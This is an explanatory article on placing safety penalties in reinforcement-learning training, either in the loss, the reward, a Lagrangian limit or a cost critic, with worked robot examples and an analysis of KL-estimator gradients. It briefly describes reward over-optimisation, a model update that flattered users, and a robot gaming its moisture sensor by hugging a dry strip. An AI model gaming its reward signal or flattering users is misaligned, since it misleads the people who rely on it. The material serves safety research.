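# Safety Penalties in the Training Loss or in the Reward Signal

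## How a policy is trained, and four places a safety term can enter

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and to tune language models. When the scores come from human judgements of a model's answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Designers usually also want the system to avoid certain behaviour while it does its task, so they often add a safety penalty, which is a number that grows with the unwanted behaviour and that training pushes down.

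A safety penalty can be added at more than one place in the training computation. The choice of place changes the signal that reaches the system's parameters, so it can change what the system ends up doing.

### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot in a hospital reaches a junction. The left turn leads through a short, freshly mopped corridor, and the right turn leads along a longer, dry route. The robot's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and initially it assigns 0.5 to each turn. Each minute of driving earns a reward of −1, and the delivery earns +10. The short route takes two minutes and the long one takes six. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. No reward depends on whether the floor is wet, so the return from the junction is 8 by the wet route and 4 by the dry one.

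With even odds, the expected return at the junction is 6. An action's *advantage* is its return minus this expected return, so the advantage is +2 for the wet corridor and −2 for the dry one. Because the expected return is unknown beforehand, many algorithms train a second model alongside the policy, called a *critic*, to estimate future return from the current situation.

The policy-gradient update then takes this form:

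$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The advantage determines how far to move along that direction, and its sign determines whether to move forwards or back. The update therefore raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

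Suppose the robot's policy has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at zero, and the robot turns left into the wet corridor with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. For a wet trip, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, and multiplying it by the advantage of 2 gives +1. For a dry trip, the gradient is −0.5 and the advantage is −2, so the product is also +1. Both trips therefore increase $\theta$. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of turning left rises from 0.5 to about 0.525, and after enough repetitions the robot nearly always drives through the water.

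To compute this gradient, programmers write a *loss*, the quantity whose gradient updates the parameters, and software differentiates it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe the usual construction, which averages the product of advantage and log-probability over a batch of samples and differentiates the result. The loss is the negative of this average. The advantage is treated as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. A penalty included in the advantage can therefore only change how strongly the update pushes on actions the policy has already tried, whereas a penalty added to the loss as a separate term contributes its own gradient.

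For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses the example of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, where the model outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to one at every step. The reward often comes only at the end of the response, from a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer.

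### PPO, GRPO and the reference policy

Reusing one batch for several updates reduces the need to collect fresh samples, but Schulman and colleagues found that with the plain loss this often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), compares each action's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that collected the batch. Once that ratio has moved more than a set distance, typically 20 per cent, in the direction indicated by the advantage, the gradient for that sample drops to zero. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the version without this clipping averaged −0.39 and the clipped version 0.82. The unclipped average is negative because that version did far worse than random on one task.

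PPO still needs a critic, which for a language model is typically another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no critic. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four robot trips with returns of 8, 8, 4 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage.

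Both algorithms commonly carry a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model. The yardstick is *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference robot turns left half the time and the trained robot turns left nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference robot instead turns left only once in a thousand trips, the divergence rises to 5.9. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the divergence becomes very large when the trained policy gives high probability to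 an action that the reference policy almost never took.

There are two reasons to keep a policy close to the model it started from. First, the starting model can already write fluent text, and unchecked training on a narrow reward can spoil that. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, added a KL penalty to the reward to keep the policy from moving too far. Second, the reward model is a flawed stand-in for human judgement. A policy trained to raise its score for long enough tends to find high-scoring answers that people do not like, a problem known as over-optimisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives this as the purpose of its KL penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, recounts a case in which a flawed signal affected users, the GPT-4o update of April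 2025 that made the model validate nearly anything. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, and the company shipped the update on 25 April, then rolled it back on 28 April.

The strength of the pull toward the reference policy depends on a weight, β. Lambert derives the optimal policy under a KL penalty in *Lecture 10*. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a robot's reference policy chooses the wet corridor half the time, β = 40 leaves the probability of that choice at 0.525. At β = 4 it is 0.73, and at β = 1 it is 0.98. The formula also shows that staying close to the reference is only as safe as the reference itself, so it does not make a robot safer if the robot already crosses wet floors half the time.

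By 2026 the KL penalty was used less in some kinds of training. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and that the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have none, while the open-source trainer open-instruct keeps a fixed β of 0.05. In one project on agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left it out. The KL penalty remains the best-documented case for studying placement, because practitioners have put the same penalty in the reward and in the loss.

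### What a gradient can reach

KL divergence depends only on probabilities that the models compute, as do the entropy of the policy (how evenly it spreads its probability) and the probability of a particular forbidden token. Software can differentiate all three directly with respect to θ.

A wet wheel is different. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the reason in the standard derivation of the policy gradient. The log-probability of a whole episode $\tau$ splits into three parts:

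$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first part is the probability of the starting situation, and the last is how the world responds to each action. Neither contains θ, so both drop out of the gradient, leaving only the policy's log-probabilities. Training therefore needs no equation for how water spreads over linoleum, but no gradient passes from the water back to the parameters either. What happened in the world can enter the update only as a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probabilities.

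A learned model can sometimes replace the missing equation. If the robot's action is a wheel speed, a network that predicts slipping from speed has a slope, and training can use that slope to adjust the policy to reduce predicted slipping. This is harder for language models, because tokens are discrete choices and a sampled sentence has no slope. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a *cost model* on human judgements of harm. The model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The policy still receives each score as a number attached to a finished response.

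### The four placements

Suppose the hospital wants the robot to avoid wet floors, and a moisture sensor under the chassis records a *cost* of 1 for each trip through water. The simplest remedy is a *reward penalty*, which subtracts β times the cost from the reward and leaves the rest of training unchanged. With β = 6, the wet corridor returns 2 and the dry one still returns 4. The advantages become −1 and +1, and the push on θ changes from +1 to −0.5, away from the water. Any β above 4 reverses the direction. The InstructGPT paper penalizes KL divergence in the same way, subtracting β times the log-probability gap from the reward at each token.

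A *loss term* bypasses the reward. The designer adds 6 times the probability of turning left directly to the loss, and the software differentiates it. When left and right are equally likely, that probability has a slope of 0.25, so the term contributes a push of −1.5. Combined with the task's +1, the total is again −0.5. The two placements give the same result here, which is probably why they look interchangeable on paper. They agree because the designer knew that the left corridor was wet. If the cleaner mops the other corridor tomorrow, the loss term will penalise the wrong turn, while the reward penalty will change with the sensor's reading.

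The two methods also differ when the mop is in its usual place. A reward penalty lowers the return of every earlier action in the episode, including the turn three corridors back that brought the robot to this junction, while the loss term as written adjusts only the probabilities at the junction. But a reward penalty has no effect until the robot drives through water in training, and if that happens once in a hundred trips, most small batches won't include it. The loss term acts on every visit to the junction, whichever way the robot turns.

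*DeepSeekMath* moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss to avoid complicating the advantage calculation, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept it there. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that a penalty on the reward at every token builds up over a response, so it may discourage long answers, which is a drawback in a model meant to reason at length.

Both remedies require the designer to guess β. In a third approach, the designer instead sets a *limit*, d, on the average cost, for instance that at most one trip in ten may cross water. Training then raises the penalty coefficient, now called the *multiplier* λ, while the average cost exceeds d and lowers it when it does not. Dai and colleagues apply this to a 7-billion-parameter language model, using the cost model to supply the cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies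 their algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian, in which PPO updates the policy and a separate gradient step updates λ.

The last placement adds a separate critic for safety, called a *cost critic*. At the junction, the reward critic predicts a future reward of 6, and the cost critic predicts a future cost of 0.5 because half the trips get wet. The wet corridor then has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +0.5. With a coefficient of 6, the combined advantage is 2 − 3 = −1, the same as under the reward penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images, estimates the two advantages separately and divides the combined result by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ does not inflate the update.

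In the table, $L_{\mathrm{PG}}$ is the ordinary policy-gradient loss, $R$ the return and $C$ the total cost of an episode. The formula for the limit follows the compact version in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). The formula for the separate critic omits PPO's clipping.

| Placement | Formula | What the designer supplies | Known user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss term | $L = L_{\mathrm{PG}} + \beta\,D(\pi_\theta)$ | A differentiable function $D$ of the policy's probabilities, and a weight β | *DeepSeek-R1*, for KL divergence |
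| Reward penalty | $r' = r - \beta c$ | A number $c$ for each step or response, and a weight β | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for KL divergence |
| Limit with a multiplier | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[R]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, by training on $R - \lambda(C - d)$ | A cost signal, a limit $d$, and a starting value and step size for λ | Dai and colleagues, for harmful responses |
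| Separate critic | $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1 + \lambda)$ | A cost signal, a second critic trained on it, and a coefficient to combine the two | *Safe RLHF-V*, for harmful responses to text and images |

A single method can fall in more than one row. A multiplier λ can act through the reward, with one critic learning the value of reward minus λ times cost, or through a separate cost critic trained without λ. The InstructGPT objective puts its KL penalty in the reward and adds a directly differentiated term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the Safe RLHF problem with both a weighted KL penalty and a cost limit. *Safe RLHF-V* includes the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost. Someone reading a training recipe therefore has to check where each penalty enters.

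With a coefficient of 6, three of the four placements gave the robot the same push, and a multiplier that had reached 6 would have done so too. The placements rarely match this closely in real training, and even in this example the arithmetic covers only what the sensor records. Suppose the robot learns to hug the wall, where a dry strip runs under the sensor. The recorded cost falls to zero while the robot's other wheels are still in the water. The arithmetic therefore can't show whether the chosen placement produces the behaviour the designer meant.

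## Choosing between a fixed weight and a stated limit

A designer who adds a safety penalty must first choose between penalising the unwanted behaviour with a fixed weight β and setting a limit d on it. The choice takes the same form whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward. Fixed weights are popular because they leave the training code almost unchanged, with one quantity to minimise and one gradient to compute.

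In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They say that training a neural network is usually a non-convex problem, so there may be no weight that leads to the answer the designer wants. If such a weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. They add that using a weight turns the requirement into a trade-off that nobody has stated.

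### A problem no weight can solve

The claim about non-convex problems rests on an example that can be checked by hand. The goal is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Here cos x can represent the task loss and sin x the harm. As x grows, the loss falls and the harm rises, so the best choice is the largest x within the limit, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x ≈ 0.52 and the loss is about 0.87.

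Now replace the limit with a weight and minimise the sum:

$$P_\beta(x) = \cos x + \beta \sin x$$

The second derivative, −cos x − β sin x, is negative between the two ends, so the curve bends downwards and its lowest point must be at an end. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and β at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where the harm is at its maximum, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where there is no harm but the task loss is at its maximum. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives arcsin ε.

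Setting the fixed weight to the multiplier at the constrained solution also fails. That multiplier is ε/√(1−ε²), or 0.58 here, and in a convex problem a fixed weight of that size would recover the solution. This problem is not convex, and the constrained solution, at x = 0.52, maximizes the weighted sum that training is meant to minimize. The sum is 1.15 there, compared with 1 and 0.58 at the ends.

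Plotting harm against loss for every x shows why. The points form a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve, and the last contact with this curve is always at an end. A designer can't easily tell whether a real network's trade-off curve bulges like this near the limit, because finding out means solving the constrained problem, as Ramirez and colleagues point out.

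An adaptive multiplier recovered arcsin ε at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only with damped updates. Without damping, it oscillated or got stuck at an end. They explain that damping works because it is equivalent to a method that adds a separate penalty on violations of the limit, so the result is partly due to that penalty rather than the multiplier.

### What the search for a weight costs

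To show how much work tuning takes, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small digit-recognition network with a penalty on the share of its connections that were active. They wanted half of them active, to within one percentage point. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5 per cent active and a weight of 1 left 25.3 per cent. Bisecting between those weights took five more runs, which left 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and finally 50.5 per cent active. The experiment shows that tuning one weight can take seven runs. It doesn't support the paper's remark that overshooting to 25.3 per cent hurt performance, because training accuracy stayed between 99.96 and 100 per cent throughout.

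Their other experiment compares the two approaches. A linear classifier is trained on 400 points, split equally between two classes, and must give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. This conflicts with accuracy, since only half the points belong to that class. The researchers took 20 values from 0 to 100 and used them first as fixed weights, then as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes met the 70 per cent minimum with 84 per cent accuracy, but none of the fixed weights achieved both. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54 per cent, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75 per cent but only 74 per cent accuracy.

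The gap between the two methods is probably smaller than that result suggests. Neighbouring weights on the grid differ by a factor of about two, and nearly all the successful multipliers settled at 1.83, between the two weights on either side of the target. According to a footnote, a finer sweep may well find a weight that works. The ten-point gap in accuracy is also between a model at 70 per cent and one that overshot to 75, so it is weak evidence of which method does better at the same level. The difference in tolerance is more convincing. The step sizes that worked span a factor of more than 40,000, because a step size affects how quickly training approaches the limit, while a weight determines where training ends up.

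The worry about unstated trade-offs is more about how organisations make decisions than about the training method. Suppose a company requires that its language model give no unsafe answers, and its engineers train with a weight of 5. Someone lowers the weight to 4 because the helpfulness scores look better. The change passes for routine tuning, but it has loosened the safety requirement by an amount nobody has recorded. Raising a stated limit from 1 per cent to 2 per cent would be much harder to miss. The worry seems right, but a company can get most of the benefit of a stated limit without changing its training method. It can put the limit in its release criteria, train with whatever weight it likes, and reject any model that exceeds the limit. The drawback is that training then does not steer the model towards the limit.

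### Why the right price may not give the right policy

In reinforcement learning, the problem in the cosine example should disappear because a policy can randomise, which replaces the bulge in the trade-off curve with a straight line. With ε = 0.5, flipping a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average harm of 0.5, which meets the limit on average, and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than the 0.87 of the best single x.

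*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a theorem. Each multiplier λ gives a maximum, over all policies, of return minus λ times excess cost. This maximum is never below the best return available within the limit. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest such maximum, over all λ, and that best return. The paper proves that the gap is zero if rewards stay within fixed bounds and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Any blend of two such descriptions also describes some policy, and return and cost are both linear in the description, so the trade-off curve never bends inward. The gap is close to zero for neural networks that can closely approximate any policy.

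The hospital robot shows what the theorem leaves open. Take the limit of one wet trip in ten. If the robot takes the wet corridor with probability p, its expected return is 4 + 4p, so the best permitted policy has p = 0.1 and a return of 4.4. With a multiplier, training maximises

$$4 + 4p - \lambda\,(p - 0.1)$$

The best choice is p = 1 when λ is below 4 and p = 0 when it is above 4. The maximum score is lowest at λ = 4, where it equals 4.4, so the gap is zero, as the theorem states. But at λ = 4 every value of p scores 4.4, including p = 1, which sends the robot through the water on every trip. The theorem therefore gives the correct λ and return but does not determine the policy.

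Two years later, the same four researchers took up this difficulty in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In their example, a patrol must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Choosing evenly between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. But if a visit to the base earns 1 and visits to the sites earn λ₁ and λ₂, no choice of weights makes that policy uniquely optimal. With both weights below 1, the patrol returns to the base as often as it can. If one site's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the patrol stays at that site permanently. With both at 1, every policy earns the same reward. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion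 for a broader class of problems that includes constrained ones. They show that no fixed reward on situations and actions can express these problems.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement-learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári, explains the underlying reason. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in a constrained problem, every optimal policy may be random. The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, but only playing the three moves equally often stays safe once the opponent adapts. In the same way, the multiplier has to keep adapting for the limit to hold.

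So the best penalty weight exists, and the best policy is a mixture of policies that score equally well under it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues obtain the mixture by letting the multiplier keep changing after training, so that the patrol switches between policies that each break the requirement but together satisfy it on average. Because the best policy is a mixture, one generally can't stop training at some step and assume that the current policy is close to the best one. Averaging all the policies seen during training would also work in principle, but storing them is impractical for large networks. Szepesvári adds that random behaviour is hard to justify to customers and regulators, for instance in a self-driving car.

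Language models are in a milder position, because they already sample their answers and often train with a KL penalty. That penalty breaks the ties. If the robot's reference policy turns left half the time, the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives odds of

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{(4-\beta)/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

With a KL weight of 1, a safety weight of 6.2 gives exactly one wet trip in ten, and any safety weight between 5.4 and 6.9 keeps the share of wet trips between 5 and 20 per cent. With a KL weight of 0.1, that range shrinks to between 4.14 and 4.29. A fixed weight can work, but it has to be chosen more precisely as the KL penalty gets weaker.

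### Charging only for the excess

Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed weights, rather than limits, for soft preferences, regularisers, and stand-in measures with no meaningful threshold. The KL penalty usually belongs in this group, since few designers could say how much divergence would make a model unacceptable.

They also exempt penalties that apply only to the violation. Such a penalty is β times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and zero when the cost is within the limit. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, the objective becomes cos x + β max(0, sin x − 0.5), and any weight above 1.73 puts the minimum exactly at arcsin ε. The designer still chooses a constant weight by hand, but it only has to exceed a threshold rather than match a particular value.

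How often the robot should take the wet corridor depends heavily on whether the penalty applies to the average or to each trip. The table gives the probability of taking it that maximises each objective, with a limit of 0.1.

| Weight β | Charge for all cost | Charge for the average's excess | Charge for each trip's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Any value | Any value from 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
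| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only the penalty on the average's excess gives the permitted one trip in ten, and it does so at any weight above 4. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions once the weight reaches the largest multiplier. The tie at 4 suggests that the weight should be strictly larger. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and choosing an enormous weight to be safe can make updates less accurate, because each update relies on data from the previous policy and the resulting error can grow in proportion to the weight. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, say that such penalty methods still need careful tuning to avoid both persistent violations and excessive caution, though they also fault adaptive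 multipliers for reacting late.

Penalizing individual episodes can impose a stricter requirement than limiting the average. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) lets the policy observe the cost it has accumulated so far and subtracts a penalty from the reward only in episodes that exceed the limit. Above some finite penalty weight, the optimal policy meets the limit on average, and as the weight grows without bound, it meets the limit in every episode. The robot would then make no wet trips at all, which is stricter than necessary if the hospital meant to allow one in ten, but correct if it meant to allow none.

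*Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains language models with the penalty on the average's excess over the limit, using a fixed weight in place of Safe RLHF's multiplier. According to its theorem, if every reward lies between −R and R and the weight is at least R/δ, the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most δ and earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy. This bound allows some violation at any finite weight, although the abstract describes the method as "guaranteeing feasibility".

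The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the best permitted policy earns a reward of zero or more, which the stated conditions don't ensure. Suppose a model can give a harmful answer with reward 1 and cost 1, or a harmless one with reward −1 and cost 0, and the limit is 0. For δ = 0.6, the theorem requires a weight of 1.67. The harmful answer then scores 1 − 1.67 = −0.67 and the harmless one −1, so the optimal policy always gives the harmful answer and exceeds the limit by 1, more than the 0.6 the theorem allows. Negative rewards are common in RLHF, since a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. Requiring a weight of 2R/δ repairs the argument. Even then, the guarantee covers the average score that a cost model gives to a perfectly optimised policy, which real training may not produce.

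The experiments support the fixed-weight penalty more strongly than the theorem does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports an ablation that tests two cost models with each of two training objectives, using human judges to rate the answers. With Safe RLHF's cost model, replacing the multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty on cost above the limit raised the share of safe answers from 64.0 to 70.3 per cent. With the new cost model, the same change raised it from 75.3 to 93.6 per cent, and raised the share of answers both safe and helpful from 65.6 to 90.3 per cent. The prompts came from the project's own evaluation set, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other prompts, but safety improved under both cost models.

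Another ablation fits the theory less well. With weights between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) remained unsafe. At a weight of 30, every answer fell in the safe region, but helpfulness dropped considerably. Meeting the limit may make some of that drop unavoidable. But an exact penalty should stop having an effect once the average is within the limit, as it does for the robot at weights of both 5 and 30. Here, training seems to have made answers much safer than the limit required. One likely cause is noise, since any batch whose average happens to exceed the limit triggers a full-strength correction. The project chose its weight by trying several, and it describes the right choice as task-dependent. Penalizing only the excess makes it easier to find a weight, but some searching is still necessary.

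### A decision rule

A fixed weight suits an unwanted behaviour if the designer would let the finished model exceed a given level of it in return for a large enough improvement at its task. The designer should still try several weights and record the level that each one produces.

If nobody would release a model that exceeded a given level of unsafe behavior, training should treat that level as a limit on the average, enforced by a multiplier or by a large enough penalty on any excess. The designer then has to test the exact checkpoint that will ship, using fresh data, because neither the average over training nor the result on training prompts shows how that checkpoint behaves. If even one occurrence is unacceptable, the penalty should apply to each episode or response instead of to the average.

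## Writing the penalty into the loss

Adding the penalty to the loss takes one line of code, and the gradient is correct if that line uses an exact formula for the average penalty. In language-model training, however, programmers usually estimate the average from sampled tokens, and differentiating that estimate can give a gradient that is the wrong size or averages to zero.

### The formula part and the sampling part

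Let $f_\theta(y)$ be the penalty on an output $y$. The policy's average penalty is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)\,f_\theta(y)$ over all outputs. Changing θ can alter this sum in two ways. It can change the penalty on each output, if the formula for the penalty contains the policy's probabilities, and it can change how often each output occurs. The product rule separates the two effects:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f_\theta(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{formula part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling part}}$$

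The sampling part uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this result the generalised policy gradient theorem in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

When software differentiates a penalty averaged over samples, it computes only the formula part of the gradient. It treats the samples as a fixed list of tokens, even though a different θ would have produced a different list. A reward penalty gives only the sampling part, because it enters the update as a plain number.

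For the hospital robot's moisture sensor, the gradient has only the sampling part, because the sensor's reading doesn't contain θ. If a programmer adds the average reading to the loss, the code runs and the logged penalty looks reasonable, but its gradient is zero. Subtracting the reading from the reward instead gives a gradient of size 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, which a weight of 6 raises to the push of 1.5 in the earlier example. A harm score from a cost model behaves like the sensor reading.

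The robot's loss term gave the same push of 1.5 because it used the exact probability of a left turn instead of a list of sampled turns. Differentiating an exact average covers both parts of the gradient. With a language model, the program can compute the exact average for a single token by summing over the whole vocabulary. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that it can't do this for a whole response, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Most training code therefore estimates the KL penalty from samples. The penalty's formula also contains the policy's probabilities, so both parts of the gradient can matter.

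### Three estimates of the same divergence

The usual estimates come from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. Write $r$ for the reference policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the trained policy's probability. Then:

$$K1 = -\log r \qquad K2 = \tfrac12(\log r)^2 \qquad K3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

K1 averages to the KL divergence over the policy's own samples, but it is negative for some tokens. K2 is never negative, but its average usually differs from the KL divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives that average as half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the squared divergence. K3 adds $r - 1$ to K1. The added term averages to zero, so K3 also averages to the KL divergence, and it is never negative.

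K3 became popular because it is less noisy than K1 when the two policies are close. In Schulman's test on two nearly identical bell curves, K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence, while K3's was 1.4 times. But K3 can be noisier than K1 when the policies are far apart. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 samples from a curve much narrower than the reference and repeated the test four times. K1's standard deviation stayed near 0.7, while K3's ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

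The discussion so far concerns how well each formula measures the divergence, but training uses the gradient, which can be quite different, as a small example shows. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. We take the gradient with respect to the first token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. As that logit increases, the first token's log-probability rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit and the second's falls at a rate of 0.8.

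The true divergence is 0.193 and its gradient is 0.222. The gradient is positive, so the divergence grows as the logit rises. Training moves against the gradient, which lowers the logit and brings the probability from 0.8 back towards 0.5.

| Estimate | Value for first token | Value for second token | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
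| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 | 0.172 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 | 0.222 |

For K1 in the reward, each value multiplies the change in that token's log-probability:

$$0.8 \times 0.470 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.916) \times (-0.8) = 0.222$$

With K1 in the loss, the average gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The reference's log-probability is a constant, so it disappears when the software differentiates K1. The remaining gradient doesn't depend on the reference and averages to zero, but it still adds noise to every batch.

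For K3 in the loss, the derivative on each token is $1 - r$ times the change in log-probability. That gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 0.300.

With K3 in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign. The penalty is 0.095 for the common token and 0.584 for the rare one, so making the rare token even less likely lowers the average penalty. Training then pushes the common token's probability above 0.8, further from the reference. With an even reference, this happens from every starting point except 0.5. With an uneven reference, the gradient can have the right sign but the wrong size. If the reference is 0.2/0.8 and the policy is 0.5/0.5, K3 in the reward gives a gradient of 0.047, while the true gradient is 0.347.

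Using K3 in both the loss and the reward restores the correct gradient, since 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. This works for any estimate whose average is the true divergence, so it fails for K2, which has a different average.

### What K3 in the loss actually penalises

The figure of 0.300 is the exact gradient of a different quantity, the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Tang and Munos prove that this holds in general for a single choice. (Researchers call the usual version the reverse KL and the swapped version the forward KL.)

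Tang and Munos regard the swap as an accident. They point out that the added term $r - 1$ can be multiplied by any constant without changing the estimate's average of 0.193, because the term averages to zero. The average gradient, however, scales with the constant. A constant of 2 gives 0.600 in the example, and a constant of 0 gives back K1, whose average gradient is zero. An estimate can therefore measure the divergence correctly on average while its gradient has almost any strength.

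The swap changes the policy that training ends up with. In place of the exponential formula that holds under the usual KL penalty, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{c - R(y)}$$

where $R$ is the return and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the hospital robot, with returns of 8 and 4 and an even reference, this puts the better-paid corridor at 0.71 when β is 4 and at 0.89 when β is 1, compared with 0.73 and 0.98 under the usual penalty. The difference grows as the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from the reference.

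This matters for safety when the reference already behaves unsafely. Suppose the hospital subtracts 8 from the reward for each wet trip, so that the wet corridor returns 0 and the dry one 4. With a KL weight of 1, the usual penalty leaves 1.8 per cent of trips wet, while K3 in the loss leaves 11 per cent. Cutting the KL weight to 0.1 practically eliminates wet trips under the usual penalty but leaves 1.2 per cent under K3. The swapped divergence heavily penalises abandoning anything the reference does often, including behaviour the designer wants to remove.

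Liu and colleagues also argue that K3 in the loss only weakly restrains behaviour that the reference almost never shows, because its factor, $1 - r$, can't exceed 1, whereas the correct factor, $-\log r$, has no upper limit. If a robot turns left on nine trips in ten and its reference did so on one in a thousand, the factor on a left turn is 6.8 for K1 in the reward and just under 1 for K3 in the loss.

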